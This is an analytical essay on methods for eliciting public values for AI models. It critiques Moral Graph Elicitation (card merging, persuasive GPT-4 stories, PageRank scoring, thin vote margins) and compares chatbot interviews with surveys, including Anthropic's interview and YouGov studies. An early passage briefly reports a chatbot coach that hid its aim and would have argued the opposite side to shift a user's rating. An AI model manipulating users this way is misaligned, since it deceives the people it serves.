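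The method draws on philosophers such as Charles Taylor, who argued in his 1977 essay on human agency that putting a vague sense of what matters into words also changes it. He still thought we could do this well or badly, because the words are supposed to be faithful to that sense. Following him, Klingefjord and colleagues treat a move to a wiser value as moral learning, which a person can justify without appealing to a universal rule.

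This is a good reply to anyone who wants an interview to have no effect on people's values. Friends, teachers and novels help people form values, and we don't consider those values fake. But some kinds of help are unacceptable, so the constructivist needs a way to identify them.

Even if Dana can explain why her new value is better, the help she received must also meet some conditions, because people who follow a chatbot's advice can find it convincing afterwards too. Openness is an obvious condition. The coach in Hong Kong fails it because it hid its aim and would have argued the other way if the first rating had been lower.

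The interviewer must also be even-handed, which researchers can test without recruiting anyone. They could write two sets of answers with the same length and detail, one for an imagined parent who learned to value curiosity and one for an imagined parent who learned to value discipline. They would then give each set to the interviewer many times. If the interviewer regularly responds to the curiosity answers with more praise and more follow-up questions, it is biased toward that value.

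A constructivist also has reason to care about the two-interviewer test. If one company's model tends to leave people with values about autonomy and another's with values about duty to family, the guide built from those values would depend on which model the researchers chose, even if each participant sincerely holds the value she ends up with. People normally form their values by talking to many others who disagree, so a fairer version of the method might have each participant talk to several different interviewers before she settles on a card.

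## Combining many people's values into one guide for a model

After participants accept their cards, the researchers have several hundred short lists of things to pay attention to, which no chatbot could follow all at once. Some cards nearly repeat each other, others suit only certain situations, and a few conflict. Moral Graph Elicitation handles this by merging the near-duplicates and then asking participants which of the remaining values are wiser.

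### Merging cards that mean the same thing

The merging starts during the interview. After GPT-4 drafts a card, but before the participant sees it, the software turns the card's list of attentional policies into an embedding, a row of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It ignores the title and summary, so two cards called "Honesty" don't match just because of their name. The software then finds the nearest cards in a shared pool, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues allow a merge only if the two cards meet four criteria:

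- Someone following one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone following the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- Both people would call any remaining difference an oversight and agree to correct both cards in the same way.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead of her own draft, and the chatbot asks how well that card represents her. Otherwise, her draft joins the pool. The pool starts empty, so the first person to express a value sets the wording for everyone who expresses it later.

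Most participants had their cards merged. About 485 people reached a card, and the final graph contained 85 values, so if each person contributed one card, around 400 of them ended up with a card that GPT-4 had first written for somebody else. When the researchers asked afterwards, 95% said the merged card represented them well, which leaves about 20 people who didn't. This is a good result, but it has the same weaknesses as people's endorsement of their own cards.

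Suppose the pool already contains "Igniting Curiosity", a real card from the trial's homework scenario, when Dana finishes her interview. Her card, "Room for curiosity", has an extra line about finishing what one starts. The criteria should keep the two cards apart, because Dana asked for that line and wouldn't call it an oversight. A model that applied the criteria too loosely would merge the cards and lose her line, while one that applied them too strictly would leave hundreds of nearly identical cards, with too few votes to compare any two of them.

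### Stories about becoming wiser

The software next groups values that could plausibly be more or less wise versions of one another. Here, a person considers value A *wiser* than value B in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by A, she no longer needs to choose by B in that context. This might be because A clarified what was really important about B, or because A balanced B with other important values.

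Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish a gain in wisdom from a shift in focus, in which someone starts to care about something different. In the homework scenario, participants saw moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity as a gain in wisdom, because both aim at a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity produces it more effectively. They did not see a move between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment as a gain in wisdom, since both are important in their own way.

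This judgement is hard to make from two lists, so GPT-4 writes a transition story about someone who moves from one value to the other. For the context "When motivation is an issue", it first decided that the discipline and curiosity cards were both really about achievement and personal growth. It then wrote that the person had learned that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. Next, it went through lines of the discipline card and explained how each had changed.

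In the finished story, the narrator used to force herself to stick to routines and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then she talks to a friend about astronomy. Her eyes light up, and she spends hours reading about it without needing discipline. She concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow.

Each participant in the trial read three stories, which the software picked for their similarity to the participant's own value. After each story, participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person in it had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from that person's old value to the new one.

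The researchers deliberately had GPT-4 write each change as a plausible gain in wisdom, so that people would judge how two values are related instead of picking a favourite. But the story supplies the argument, the evidence and the happy ending, and a participant who answers "no" has to disagree with the narrator about the narrator's own life. This story is also about an adult's hobby, while the scenario is about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, so someone could agree that the astronomer learned something and still think the boy needs a routine.

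GPT-4 could also have written the reverse story. A man's curiosity leaves him with five half-built telescopes until he joins a club that meets every Tuesday, whether or not anyone feels like it. By spring he has finished one telescope and seen Saturn's rings, and he realises that his curiosity had needed discipline. Many people who approved of the first story would probably approve of this one too.

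To measure the effect of the storytelling, researchers could randomly assign half the voters to read a story in which someone moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half to read the reverse. Suppose 80% of the first group say the change made the person wiser. If only 30% of the second group say the same, the arrow reflects what people think of the two values. If 75% do, it mostly reflects GPT-4's skill as a writer.

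Klingefjord and colleagues call this susceptibility to the model's bias an obvious drawback, and say more work is needed on how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real stories from participants' chats instead, though somebody would still have to choose which ones to show. Dana's pancake recipe would be a good choice, since it is about a child and nobody wrote it to win a vote.

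### What the graph contains

Klingefjord and colleagues define a moral graph formally as G = (S, C, U, V, E).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| S | Scenarios in which it is unclear how a model should behave | The three messages to ChatGPT |
| C | Moral contexts, short phrases for the morally relevant aspect of a scenario | "When motivation is an issue" |
| U | Users, the people who take part | 500 Americans |
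| V | Values, after merging | 85 values cards |
| E | Edges, the arrows from a less wise value to a wiser one in a particular context | 100 arrows |

Researchers supply the scenarios (S) and the people (U), and the procedure produces contexts (C), values (V) and arrows from one value to a wiser one (E). They write this as MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E). A language model writes the contexts, and each arrow applies only within its own context. For example, curiosity can be wiser than discipline when motivation is the problem, but discipline can still be wiser when a child is about to run into the road.

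Some theoretical work supports keeping contexts separate. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for combining moral evaluations violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a group to rank X above Y if every member does. It interprets the violation as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. The paradox could easily affect values cards too, for example if people choose from the cards they see and the software shows one card more often than another.

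| | Abortion scenario | Homework scenario | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card X chosen | 9 of 10 times (90%) | 27 of 90 times (30%) | 36 of 100 times (36%) |
| Card Y chosen | 72 of 90 times (80%) | 2 of 10 times (20%) | 74 of 100 times (74%) |

A researcher who pooled the votes would pick card Y, although people in both scenarios chose card X more readily.

### Passing votes along the arrows

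To find the winning values for each context, the researchers used PageRank, a formula Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A value in a moral graph scores well if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values, just as a web page scores well if other high-scoring pages link to it.

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* gives the reasoning behind this. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice considers Betty wise on this subject, it might be fair to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this approach to hiring for an unusual job. An employer could ask everyone to name the best person they know and then follow the chain of referrals, instead of having the whole world vote on the candidates.

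A small invented graph shows how the formula works. It has four values (A, B, D and E) and three arrows (B to A, E to A and A to D). An imaginary reader moves from card to card. With a probability of 0.85 (the damping factor), she follows an arrow from the card she is on, and otherwise she jumps to a card at random. If no arrow leads away from her card, she always jumps at random. A card's score is the share of her time she spends on it.

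Let t be the score that each card gets from random jumps. No arrows lead to B or E, so each of them scores t. The other two scores follow from the arrows:

- A = t + 0.85 × (B + E) = 2.7t
- D = t + 0.85 × A = 3.295t

The four scores must add up to 1, so 7.995t = 1 and t is about 0.125.

| Value | Incoming arrows | Score | Score without the arrow from A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.412 | 0.175 |
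| A | 2 | 0.338 | 0.474 |
| B | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| E | 0 | 0.125 | 0.175 |

D wins with one incoming arrow against A's two, because its arrow comes from a value that did well itself. The designers want this result, and a simple count of arrows would have picked A instead. But without that one arrow, A would win easily and D would tie for last place.

The result also depends on the damping factor. In this graph, D beats A if the factor is above 0.5, ties with A at 0.5, and loses below that. Klingefjord and colleagues don't state the value they used (0.85 is a common choice). The original design included a similar setting for how far to follow the arrows, which *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes as a possible tradeoff between wisdom and democratic legitimacy. Developers who want to claim that the public chose a model's values should publish the setting they used and check whether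 changing it changes the winners.

### How many votes support each arrow

With three votes each, 500 people cast at most 1,500 votes. Spread over 100 arrows, that is an average of 15 per arrow, and fewer if some of the votes went to stories that never produced one. The 95% margin of error for 15 votes, when opinion is about evenly divided, is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.25, or 25 percentage points either way.

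Suppose that nine of 15 voters (60%) approve of the move from A to D. Support in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%. If two of the nine had answered "no", there would have been no arrow from A to D, and A would have won instead of D.

Recruiting more people has a limited effect on the margin of error. Halving it takes four times as many votes, or 60 per arrow, which means 2,000 participants for a graph of the same size. But the graph would also grow, because new participants bring new values and each new value needs its own arrows. Showing everyone more stories would help, but the process already takes 15 minutes.

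It is also unclear how many arrows had enough votes. The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the trial, from October 2023, counts 71 potential arrows with enough votes to consider, but the team dropped two because voters disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper counts 100 arrows and doesn't explain the difference. The team may have gathered more votes in between or lowered the number it required. If it lowered the requirement, roughly 30 of the arrows have less support than the team originally required.

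The two accounts also describe different voting rules. In the first report, participants could also answer that the two values were unrelated or that the person had become less wise. The team dropped an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were widely scattered. The paper mentions only the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure", and a simple majority rule. If eight of 15 people voted "yes" and the other seven thought the person had become less wise, the paper's rule would keep the arrow, but the earlier rule would probably reject it.

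### One small cycle

A moral graph is inconsistent if its arrows form a loop, for example if people judge discipline wiser than family harmony, family harmony wiser than curiosity, and curiosity wiser than discipline. The trial's graph had only one small loop, and the researchers ignored its arrows when they ranked the values. They present the rarity of loops as a sign that a representative sample of Americans could build a coherent graph on divisive topics.

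However, a graph with few arrows has few chances to contain a contradiction. Suppose each scenario had about 28 values and 33 arrows, with the arrows placed and pointed at random. The three scenarios together would contain, on average, about 1.5 cycles of three values and 1.1 cycles of four. The one cycle found is only slightly better than chance. This comparison is rough because the real arrows connect values that GPT-4 had already grouped as related, and tightly connected groups leave more room for cycles.

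The graph's coherence may also come partly from GPT-4, which proposed which value in a pair was wiser and then wrote a story to support the proposal. If it ranks values consistently and participants mostly approve of well-told stories, the graph will be coherent even if the participants have no consistent ranking of their own.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Stober, 2026) found that pooling a language model's answers produced a consistent ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices. The result is about models rather than people, but it suggests that a consistent combined ranking may not reflect what individuals think. Nobody in the trial ranked more than a few values, so we don't know whether any one participant would agree with the whole graph.

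PageRank relies on a similar assumption. When the formula passes votes from B through A to D, it treats D as wiser than B, even if nobody has compared them. Alice had a reason to trust Betty's judgement, but the people who voted on the move from A to D had only read a story about it and may not have held value A themselves. Wisdom also may not always accumulate this way. A parent might become wiser by moving from strict rules to flexibility, and wiser again by moving from flexibility to predictability, without predictability being wiser than strict rules. Researchers could check this by writing some stories that go straight from B to D.

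### Did experience rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the graph can surface expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. For the abortion scenario, they used personal experience as a stand-in for expertise. The 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion produced 20 values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", with about 13 people. As the researchers added votes from more participants, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

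This fits the idea that people can recognise a wise value they wouldn't have thought of themselves. But it is one value in one scenario. About 47 other people with the same experience produced 19 other values, and the researchers don't report how those values fared. They also don't say how often people without this experience arrived at "Informed Autonomy". If it was just as common among them, its rise has little to do with expertise. A leaning towards autonomy in GPT-4's stories could also produce this rise.

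The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card would probably count as an expert too, because she had a pregnancy scare herself, but her card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth" in its part of the graph. Under the winning card, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience. So experience can't fully explain which values rank higher. A better test would follow all 20 values and compare them with the values of people who had no such experience.

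### Cards that fit every scenario

Participants were as likely to choose a card from another scenario as one from their own, at about 38% for each. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but the same result would appear if the cards were too general to belong to any scenario. The software also drew some of the cards from those earlier participants had chosen most often, which favours cards with broad appeal.

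The result is also awkward for the method because one of the researchers' main arguments against voting is that values depend heavily on context. If so, a card should do somewhat better in the scenario it came from, but these cards did no better.

Researchers could test whether a card is broadly useful or just vague by adding a scenario that most cards should not fit, such as a user in a queue asking for a quick currency conversion. If participants still choose a card about deep reflection 38% of the time, they are probably responding to its pleasant wording.

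### Two versions of the 89% figure

At the end, participants saw their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. The paper's main text reports that 89% of participants agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead describes the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own.

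The two descriptions support different conclusions. A candidate can accept that she lost an election fairly without thinking her opponent was the better choice. If the main text is right, the figure shows that people accept how the process treated them. Only the appendix's description would show that people whose values lost were persuaded.

Klingefjord and colleagues need the stronger version for some of their other claims, such as that most participants who began with an ideological answer were impressed by the winning value in their part of the graph. That claim also requires a separate figure for those participants, which they don't give. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card had begun by calling abortion murder, and it would be interesting to know whether she thought a card about personal conscience was wiser than her own. They also cite the result as support for passing votes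 along at least one arrow, but a participant can agree that a value's position is fair without agreeing with the arrow that leads away from it.

### Voting, bridging or leaving it open

The simplest alternative to a moral graph is to let people vote on the cards and choose the most popular. Klingefjord and colleagues object that voting ignores context and stops people from learning from one another, and so picks "the fat middle of wisdom". But voting is easy to understand, and voters can answer the question without reading a story first. It is also more precise, since 500 people voting on a single card give a margin of error of about 4 points instead of 25.

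Bridging favours options supported by people who usually disagree, even if another option has more votes overall. Collective Constitutional AI uses bridging to choose among statements from the public. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the chosen statements are often vague, and give the example "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Edelman and colleagues add that plain statements have no structure to show how they relate to one another or what should count as a value.

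Both complaints are mostly about the statements, not the vote-counting method. Researchers could apply bridging to a moral graph by drawing an arrow only if majorities of both Republicans and Democrats support it. In the trial, this would have left about seven votes per party for each arrow, which is far too few.

The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that its graph doesn't need a bridging formula because it keeps only arrows that few people dispute. The institute found cases in which a Republican chose one value, a Democrat chose another, and both judged a third value wiser. But the team searched the data for such cases, so the examples show that such agreement happens, but not how often.

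Leaving out disputed arrows gives different results from bridging. In these invented cases, 100 people vote on an arrow, and bridging requires a majority in every group.

| Votes | Majority voting | Bridging | Leaving disputes unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 yes, 40 no; 45 of 50 Democrats and 15 of 50 Republicans say yes | Arrow | No arrow | No arrow |
| 60 yes, 40 no; 30 of 50 in each party say yes | Arrow | Arrow | No arrow |
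| 90 yes, 10 no; all ten members of a small religious group say no | Arrow | No arrow, if the group is counted separately | Arrow |

The last row is the most worrying for a method meant to serve everyone. A rule based only on the total number of objections will overlook a small group that objects unanimously. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* predicted that conflicts between groups would produce cycles, because each side would vote for arrows in its own direction. But when one side is much larger, its votes decide the direction and no cycle forms.

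Klingefjord and colleagues left a conflict unresolved about 4% of the time. They see this as a form of pluralism, because it leaves the model free to use its discretion. Leaving a conflict unresolved acknowledges the disagreement, and it is better than declaring a winner on a vote of eight to seven. But the chatbot still has to reply to the user, so in practice the developers who train it make the choice.

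A missing arrow can also mean that nobody compared the two values. If the 85 values were spread evenly over the three scenarios, about 1,160 pairs of values would share a scenario, but the graph has only 100 arrows. The researchers could mark the disputed pairs and publish the votes on each side, broken down by group. Developers could then distinguish pairs the public disagreed on from pairs nobody was asked to compare.

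## Chatbot interviews compared with direct surveys

A direct survey asks everyone the same fixed questions, so researchers know who had the chance to answer each one. It also takes participants less time than an interview, and their time accounts for most of the cost. Chatbot interviews are therefore worth building mainly if they capture people's values better than surveys do. Recent experiments suggest that people tell a chatbot things they would leave out of a survey. But because each conversation is different, it is hard to count how many people share a view.

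### What people add when someone asks

In August 2024, Geiecke and Jaravel asked 466 Americans what makes their lives meaningful. They randomly assigned each person to either an AI interviewer or a form with three open-ended questions and text boxes for the answers. They asked people who got the form to spend about 15 minutes on the first question.

The interviewed group wrote 460 words on average, and the other group wrote 190. Two sociology PhD students then read 20 pairs, each with an interview and a set of written answers that ranked similarly for length. They thought the interview gave a deeper understanding of the person in 30 of their 40 comparisons, and the written answers in one.

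Respondents' own ratings differed less. When asked how well the text summed up what gives them a sense of meaning, the interviewed group gave an average score of 3.58 out of 4 and the form group gave 3.45, even though the form group's texts had less than half as many words. This is a reason to be careful with the GPT-4 trial, in which 89.1% of participants said their values expressed what they cared about. The trial had no group that filled in a form, and people might have said much the same about a paragraph they wrote themselves.

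It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from adapting the questions to each person. Geiecke and Jaravel describe an experiment in which Cuevas and colleagues compared an AI interviewer with a simpler version that asked everyone the same follow-up questions. Participants were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewer, but their answers were no richer on the researchers' measures. A form with fixed questions such as "Why is that important to you?" and "Can you give an example?" might therefore get some of the same detail.

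Still, people interviewed about meaning gave answers that a list of options could easily have left out. About 17% named caring for a pet as a major source of meaning, as many as named religion or spirituality, which any such list would have included.

### Chatbots against human interviewers

Social scientists trust interviews largely because of what skilled human interviewers have achieved with them, so it matters whether a chatbot interviews nearly as well. Sociologists judged 20 of Geiecke and Jaravel's AI interviews comparable to an average human expert's, but gave none of them the top grade. They often disagreed about the same transcript, and the correlation between their grades was just 0.41.

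In a second test, eight sociology PhD students graded interviews conducted by people and by AI without being told which was which. They graded each transcript twice, once against human experts interviewing by text chat and once against human experts interviewing face to face. The scale ran from 1 to 5, where 3 meant as good as an average human expert.

| Interview | Compared with an expert in a text chat | Compared with an expert face to face |
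|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so chance could explain many of the differences between them. The human interviewers did noticeably worse in a text chat than in person. Most comparisons have both the AI and the human interview by text chat, so they may make AI look better than it would against a human interviewing in person.

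*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised comparison of human and AI interviewers at a Danish university. Students typed answers about times when they had needed help with their studies, and all the interviewers followed the same guide. The human interviewers had some training but were not experts. The AI was a small, 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers ran on their own machines.

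| | AI interviewer (20 students) | Human interviewer (21 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters typed per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters typed per answer | 112 | 150 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected 65% more text than human interviewers did, mainly because it asked more questions. It took about 3 seconds to produce a question, while a person took about 39. The number of questions also depended partly on the settings, since seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the guide's maximum of 44. Answers to the AI's questions were shorter, though that difference could be due to chance. Fourteen considered answers may be more useful than 31 brief ones for learning what a student cares about.

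The gap in specificity was too small for the experiment to detect reliably. The results are consistent with a small advantage for the AI, but also with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points, which would be substantial on a five-point scale. The researchers discarded all four AI interviews from the first day because the system repeated questions and, in one case, produced long off-topic passages. They then fixed the system, so the table covers only AI interviews conducted after the fix.

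The 40-person pilot in *AInterviewer* is the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence, even though their figures differ slightly.

Neither study asked people to defend a moral conviction to someone who might disagree. A chatbot could have an advantage in that situation. Among the people Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed about meaning, 43% said they would choose an AI again and 19% said they would prefer a human. Some of those who chose the AI said they could be honest without feeling judged.

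### An interview followed by a questionnaire

Two people can give the same answer to a survey for very different reasons. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, give the hypothetical example of three people who all want less immigration. One has recently had trouble finding a flat and blames the housing shortage. Another likes his immigrant colleagues but distinguishes between "sustainable" and "excessive" immigration. The third is repeating what her family thinks. The researchers ran a study in Germany to look for such differences.

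Each participant talked to an AI interviewer about migration for around ten minutes, then answered the migration questions from a major German election survey. On an 11-point scale, where higher numbers mean more restriction, supporters of the centre-left SPD averaged 5.2 and supporters of the liberal FDP averaged 6.6. Their reasoning differed more than one would expect from these scores. Social cohesion made up 19% of the topics SPD supporters raised in the interviews and 9% of those FDP supporters raised. Wuttke and colleagues treat such contrasts as illustrations, not as estimates for the whole population.

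Putting the interview before the questionnaire was a good choice, because people might otherwise have borrowed the questionnaire's vocabulary in the interview. But ten minutes of talking about migration could also change how someone fills in a questionnaire. Including a group that took only the questionnaire would have made it possible to measure that effect.

The researchers also randomly assigned people to speak, to type, or to choose between the two. Speakers produced about 609 words on average and typists about 300. Typing seems to have tired people, because their answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. But speaking caused more technical trouble, with 44% of speakers reporting some difficulty giving answers, compared with 21% of typists. Most people who had the choice picked typing.

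Participants said the interview captured their views much better than the questionnaire did, and they found it more engaging. But many said they would prefer the questionnaire next time, especially those who had typed their answers. This matters because the method depends on people's willingness to think hard and write at length.

The good ratings also come only from people who stayed. The researchers assigned 1,039 people and analysed 571. They lost about a quarter because they couldn't match the interview to the questionnaire; matching relied on participants typing in an ID number correctly. Many others dropped out, most often when they had to speak. Some of the people who disliked the interview most probably left before rating it.

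### Anthropic asks twice

In late 2025, Anthropic ran a large set of interviews and a large survey about what people want from AI, and the two gave very different results.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the interviews. For one week in December, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to its AI interviewer, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did. Claude then sorted the answers into categories. It recorded one main wish for each person but could record several concerns.

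For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) hired the polling company YouGov, which questioned 51,993 people aged 16 or over across the United States. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity within each state, then weighted the answers to match the population.

| | Interviews | Public Record survey |
|---|---|---|
| Question about hopes | "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" | Choose your top three from a list of 17 |
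| Most common hope | Professional excellence, 19% | Curing diseases, 48% |
| Question about fears | Could AI develop in ways that go against your vision or values? | Flag and rate 20 possible harms |
| Most common fear | Unreliability, 27% | Job loss, 64% |
| Worried about jobs | 22% | 64% |

Much of the gap in the last row probably comes from the difference in questions, though Claude users may also be unusually relaxed about their jobs. Among Americans in the survey who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss. In the interviews, about 25% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy as a concern. These two groups aren't the same, but they should be more alike than Claude users and the general public, and the survey figure is still more than twice as high.

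The survey showed people the words "job loss", or something like them, and counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The interview counted only people who brought the subject up. Someone who spent her ten minutes talking about false information from chatbots might also fear for her job, but Claude would not have counted her. The survey has the opposite problem because a list of 20 harms can prompt mild worry about things a person had never considered, so neither figure is the true share of worried people.

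The hopes differ for a similar reason. The interview question "What would AI do for you?" invites a personal answer, while a survey list that includes curing cancer invites a public-spirited one. In the interviews, hopes of transforming society totaled 9%. A developer might build a better office assistant after reading only the interviews, but fund medical research after reading only the survey.

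Fixed questions allow comparisons that the interviews can't. In the survey, 71% of Americans said the government should have a role in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Everyone saw the same questions, so different conversations can't explain the gap between the parties. But the figures don't show what sort of regulation people have in mind, or what a company would have to do to earn their trust.

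Researchers can make interviews more comparable by fixing the main questions, as Anthropic did, and leaving only the follow-ups to the model. *AInterviewer* also lets researchers require the exact wording of each main question. Follow-ups still differ from person to person, so a reason that appears only after a follow-up is hard to count fairly.

### From e-mail to family dinner

The most interesting claim in Anthropic's interviews depends on the interviewer's follow-up questions. Many people first said they wanted AI to make them more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some started talking about their families. In Anthropic's account, a wish to automate e-mail "became, in actuality," a wish for more time with family. A worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

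This is the same kind of question that led Dana from confiscating a computer to making room for curiosity, and it is useful because it brings out the reason behind a first answer. If people want productivity so that they can go home earlier, an assistant that helps them take on twice as much work has failed them. A survey with "productivity" on its list would have recorded only the first answer.

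However, Anthropic doesn't report how many people changed direction. After the follow-up questions, Claude put 11% of people in the category for free time, and the largest group, 19%, still wanted to do better work. The follow-up questions also steer people toward certain answers. If an interviewer keeps asking what a goal is for, most people will eventually arrive at family, health or happiness, whether they began with e-mail or a new roof. They still want the help they first asked for.

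Anthropic could measure the shift with the transcripts it already has. Raters who don't know the hypothesis could classify each participant's wish from the opening answer alone, then from the whole interview, and count how often the two classifications differ. It would also help to ask participants at the end of the interview which of the two wishes matters more to them.

### Who chose to take part

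Anthropic interviewed 80,508 people, all of whom already used Claude and chose to talk to it about AI. It would be meaningless to apply the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about a third of a percentage point, because more volunteers of the same kind don't make up for leaving out people who never saw the invitation.

Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that asking about hopes before fears may have encouraged positive answers. The day after publication, it also corrected its claim that 67% of people worldwide view AI positively, replacing it with the claim that 67% of *interviewees* were positive on balance.

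The Public Record survey shows how much leaving people out can affect the results. Among Americans who don't use AI, 70% were worried about job loss, 16 points more than among people who use it daily at work. Only about 6% of Americans used AI every day for both work and personal life, and this group was less worried about every harm the survey listed.

Self-selection can also change which patterns are visible. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that interviewees whose work AI had sped up the most were more worried about losing their jobs than those with moderate speedups. The survey found that people who used AI more were less worried, with more worry among people who don't use AI at all than among those who use it at work every day. Both findings can be true, because the interviews include no non-users. Someone reading only the interviews might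 conclude that using AI makes people anxious about work.

The survey has its own selection problem, since YouGov draws on people who have joined an online panel. Weighting can correct for having too many graduates, but not for graduates on the panel being more at ease with technology than other graduates. The reported margin of 0.6 points covers only chance differences in who took part.

Chatbot interviews don't have to rely on volunteers. The GPT-4 trial used quotas, and Anthropic could have used its interviewer with YouGov's panel. But an interview takes more effort than a questionnaire, so more people are likely to drop out, even from a well-chosen sample, as happened in the German study.

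### The model that reads the answers

Survey respondents classify their own answers by ticking a box, but researchers have to classify what people say in an interview, and they usually use a language model to do so when there are tens of thousands of transcripts. Interviewing therefore moves part of the measurement problem from writing the questions to interpreting the answers.

The rule for classification can matter as much as the answers. Anthropic's interviews produced these pairs of figures from the same people:

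| Subject | Narrower count | Broader count |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10% named it as the main way AI had helped towards their vision | 33% discussed it as a benefit anywhere in the interview |
| Emotional support | 6% named it as the main way AI had helped towards their vision | 16% discussed it as a benefit anywhere in the interview |
| Unreliability | 27% raised it when the interviewer asked about concerns | 37% discussed it as a harm anywhere in the interview |

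All six figures may be correct, but people can cite 6% to argue that emotional support is a minor use of AI, or 16% to argue that it isn't.

Claude also inferred details that people had not been asked about. For the economics report, it inferred people's occupations from passing remarks, but it could identify a career stage for only about half of them. For 42% of people, it could not tell how they thought AI had affected their productivity. People who mention such things may differ from people who don't. Anthropic warns that some of these inferences could be wrong and recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys.

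Even an accurate classifier can badly distort how common a rare view appears. Suppose 5% of people hold a certain view, and the model correctly spots 90% of them. It also wrongly finds the view in 5% of everyone else. The share it reports would be

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, or about 9%.

The model classifies nearly 95% of the interviews correctly, but its estimate of the group's size is almost twice the true size. Interviewing more people doesn't correct the estimate, because the model makes the same errors at the same rate.

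Researchers can correct the total if human coders read a sample and measure both kinds of error. The corrected share is the reported share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate:

(0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05, or 5%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample of interviews that the human coders read. If they had read 400 interviews from people without the view, the margin of error on the false-alarm rate would be about 2 percentage points, and the true share of people with the view could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 7%. That range is wide for a study with 80,000 interviews, and it would be wider if the coders often disagreed.

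The errors can also differ between groups. Claude classified 19% of East Asian respondents as mainly wanting personal transformation, compared with 14% of respondents worldwide. This could be a real cultural difference, but a similar gap would appear if the model were more likely to assign that label to answers written in Korean than to equivalent answers in English. Ruling this out requires human coders for each major language, which is expensive when people have answered in 70 languages.

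Geiecke and Jaravel offer a reasonable standard for such checks. They gave the model one transcript at a time, asked a single yes-or-no question about it, and had it justify the answer in a sentence. Research assistants coded transcripts independently. The correlation between the model and the humans was 84% as high as that between two humans, so the model performed fairly close to an ordinary human coder. Wuttke and colleagues instead had a model propose the labels and trained researchers review them. This is quicker, but reviewers may accept a plausible label even when they would have chosen a different one on their own.

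Anthropic says that its researchers work with the tool throughout the analysis to validate and interpret what it finds. It published a manual validation for an earlier study in the *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), but validation in one study doesn't carry over to another because the categories are different. Validation matters more than usual for the 80,508 interviews because Claude asked the questions, classified the answers and helped to choose the quotations. If it overlooked something during the interviews, it could easily overlook the same thing in the later stages.

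### Checking somebody else's result

Researchers can repeat a survey by asking a new sample the same questions. Anthropic plans to do this regularly with Public Record to see how attitudes change. Outside teams could also do it, and if they got 40% where Anthropic got 64%, they would have a clear disagreement to investigate.

Chatbot interviews are harder to repeat than direct surveys because the model decides some of the questions. Just before their fieldwork, Wuttke and colleagues tried switching from GPT-4o to the newly released GPT-5, but the interviews became unfocused and far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. A team that repeated the study years later might have to use a different model, and couldn't easily tell whether different results came from a change in the public's views or from the new model. Guven and colleagues used a model they could store, partly to avoid this problem.

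Ideally, outsiders would reclassify the original transcripts, but personal stories can identify people even without their names. Guven and colleagues published their prompts, code and scores but kept the transcripts private, as they had promised participants. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, Anthropic's terms allow it to share participants' data with outside researchers, depending on each participant's choices. Letting a few independent teams classify a random sample of a thousand interviews would increase the percentages' credibility more than interviewing another 80,000 people.

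### Which one to use

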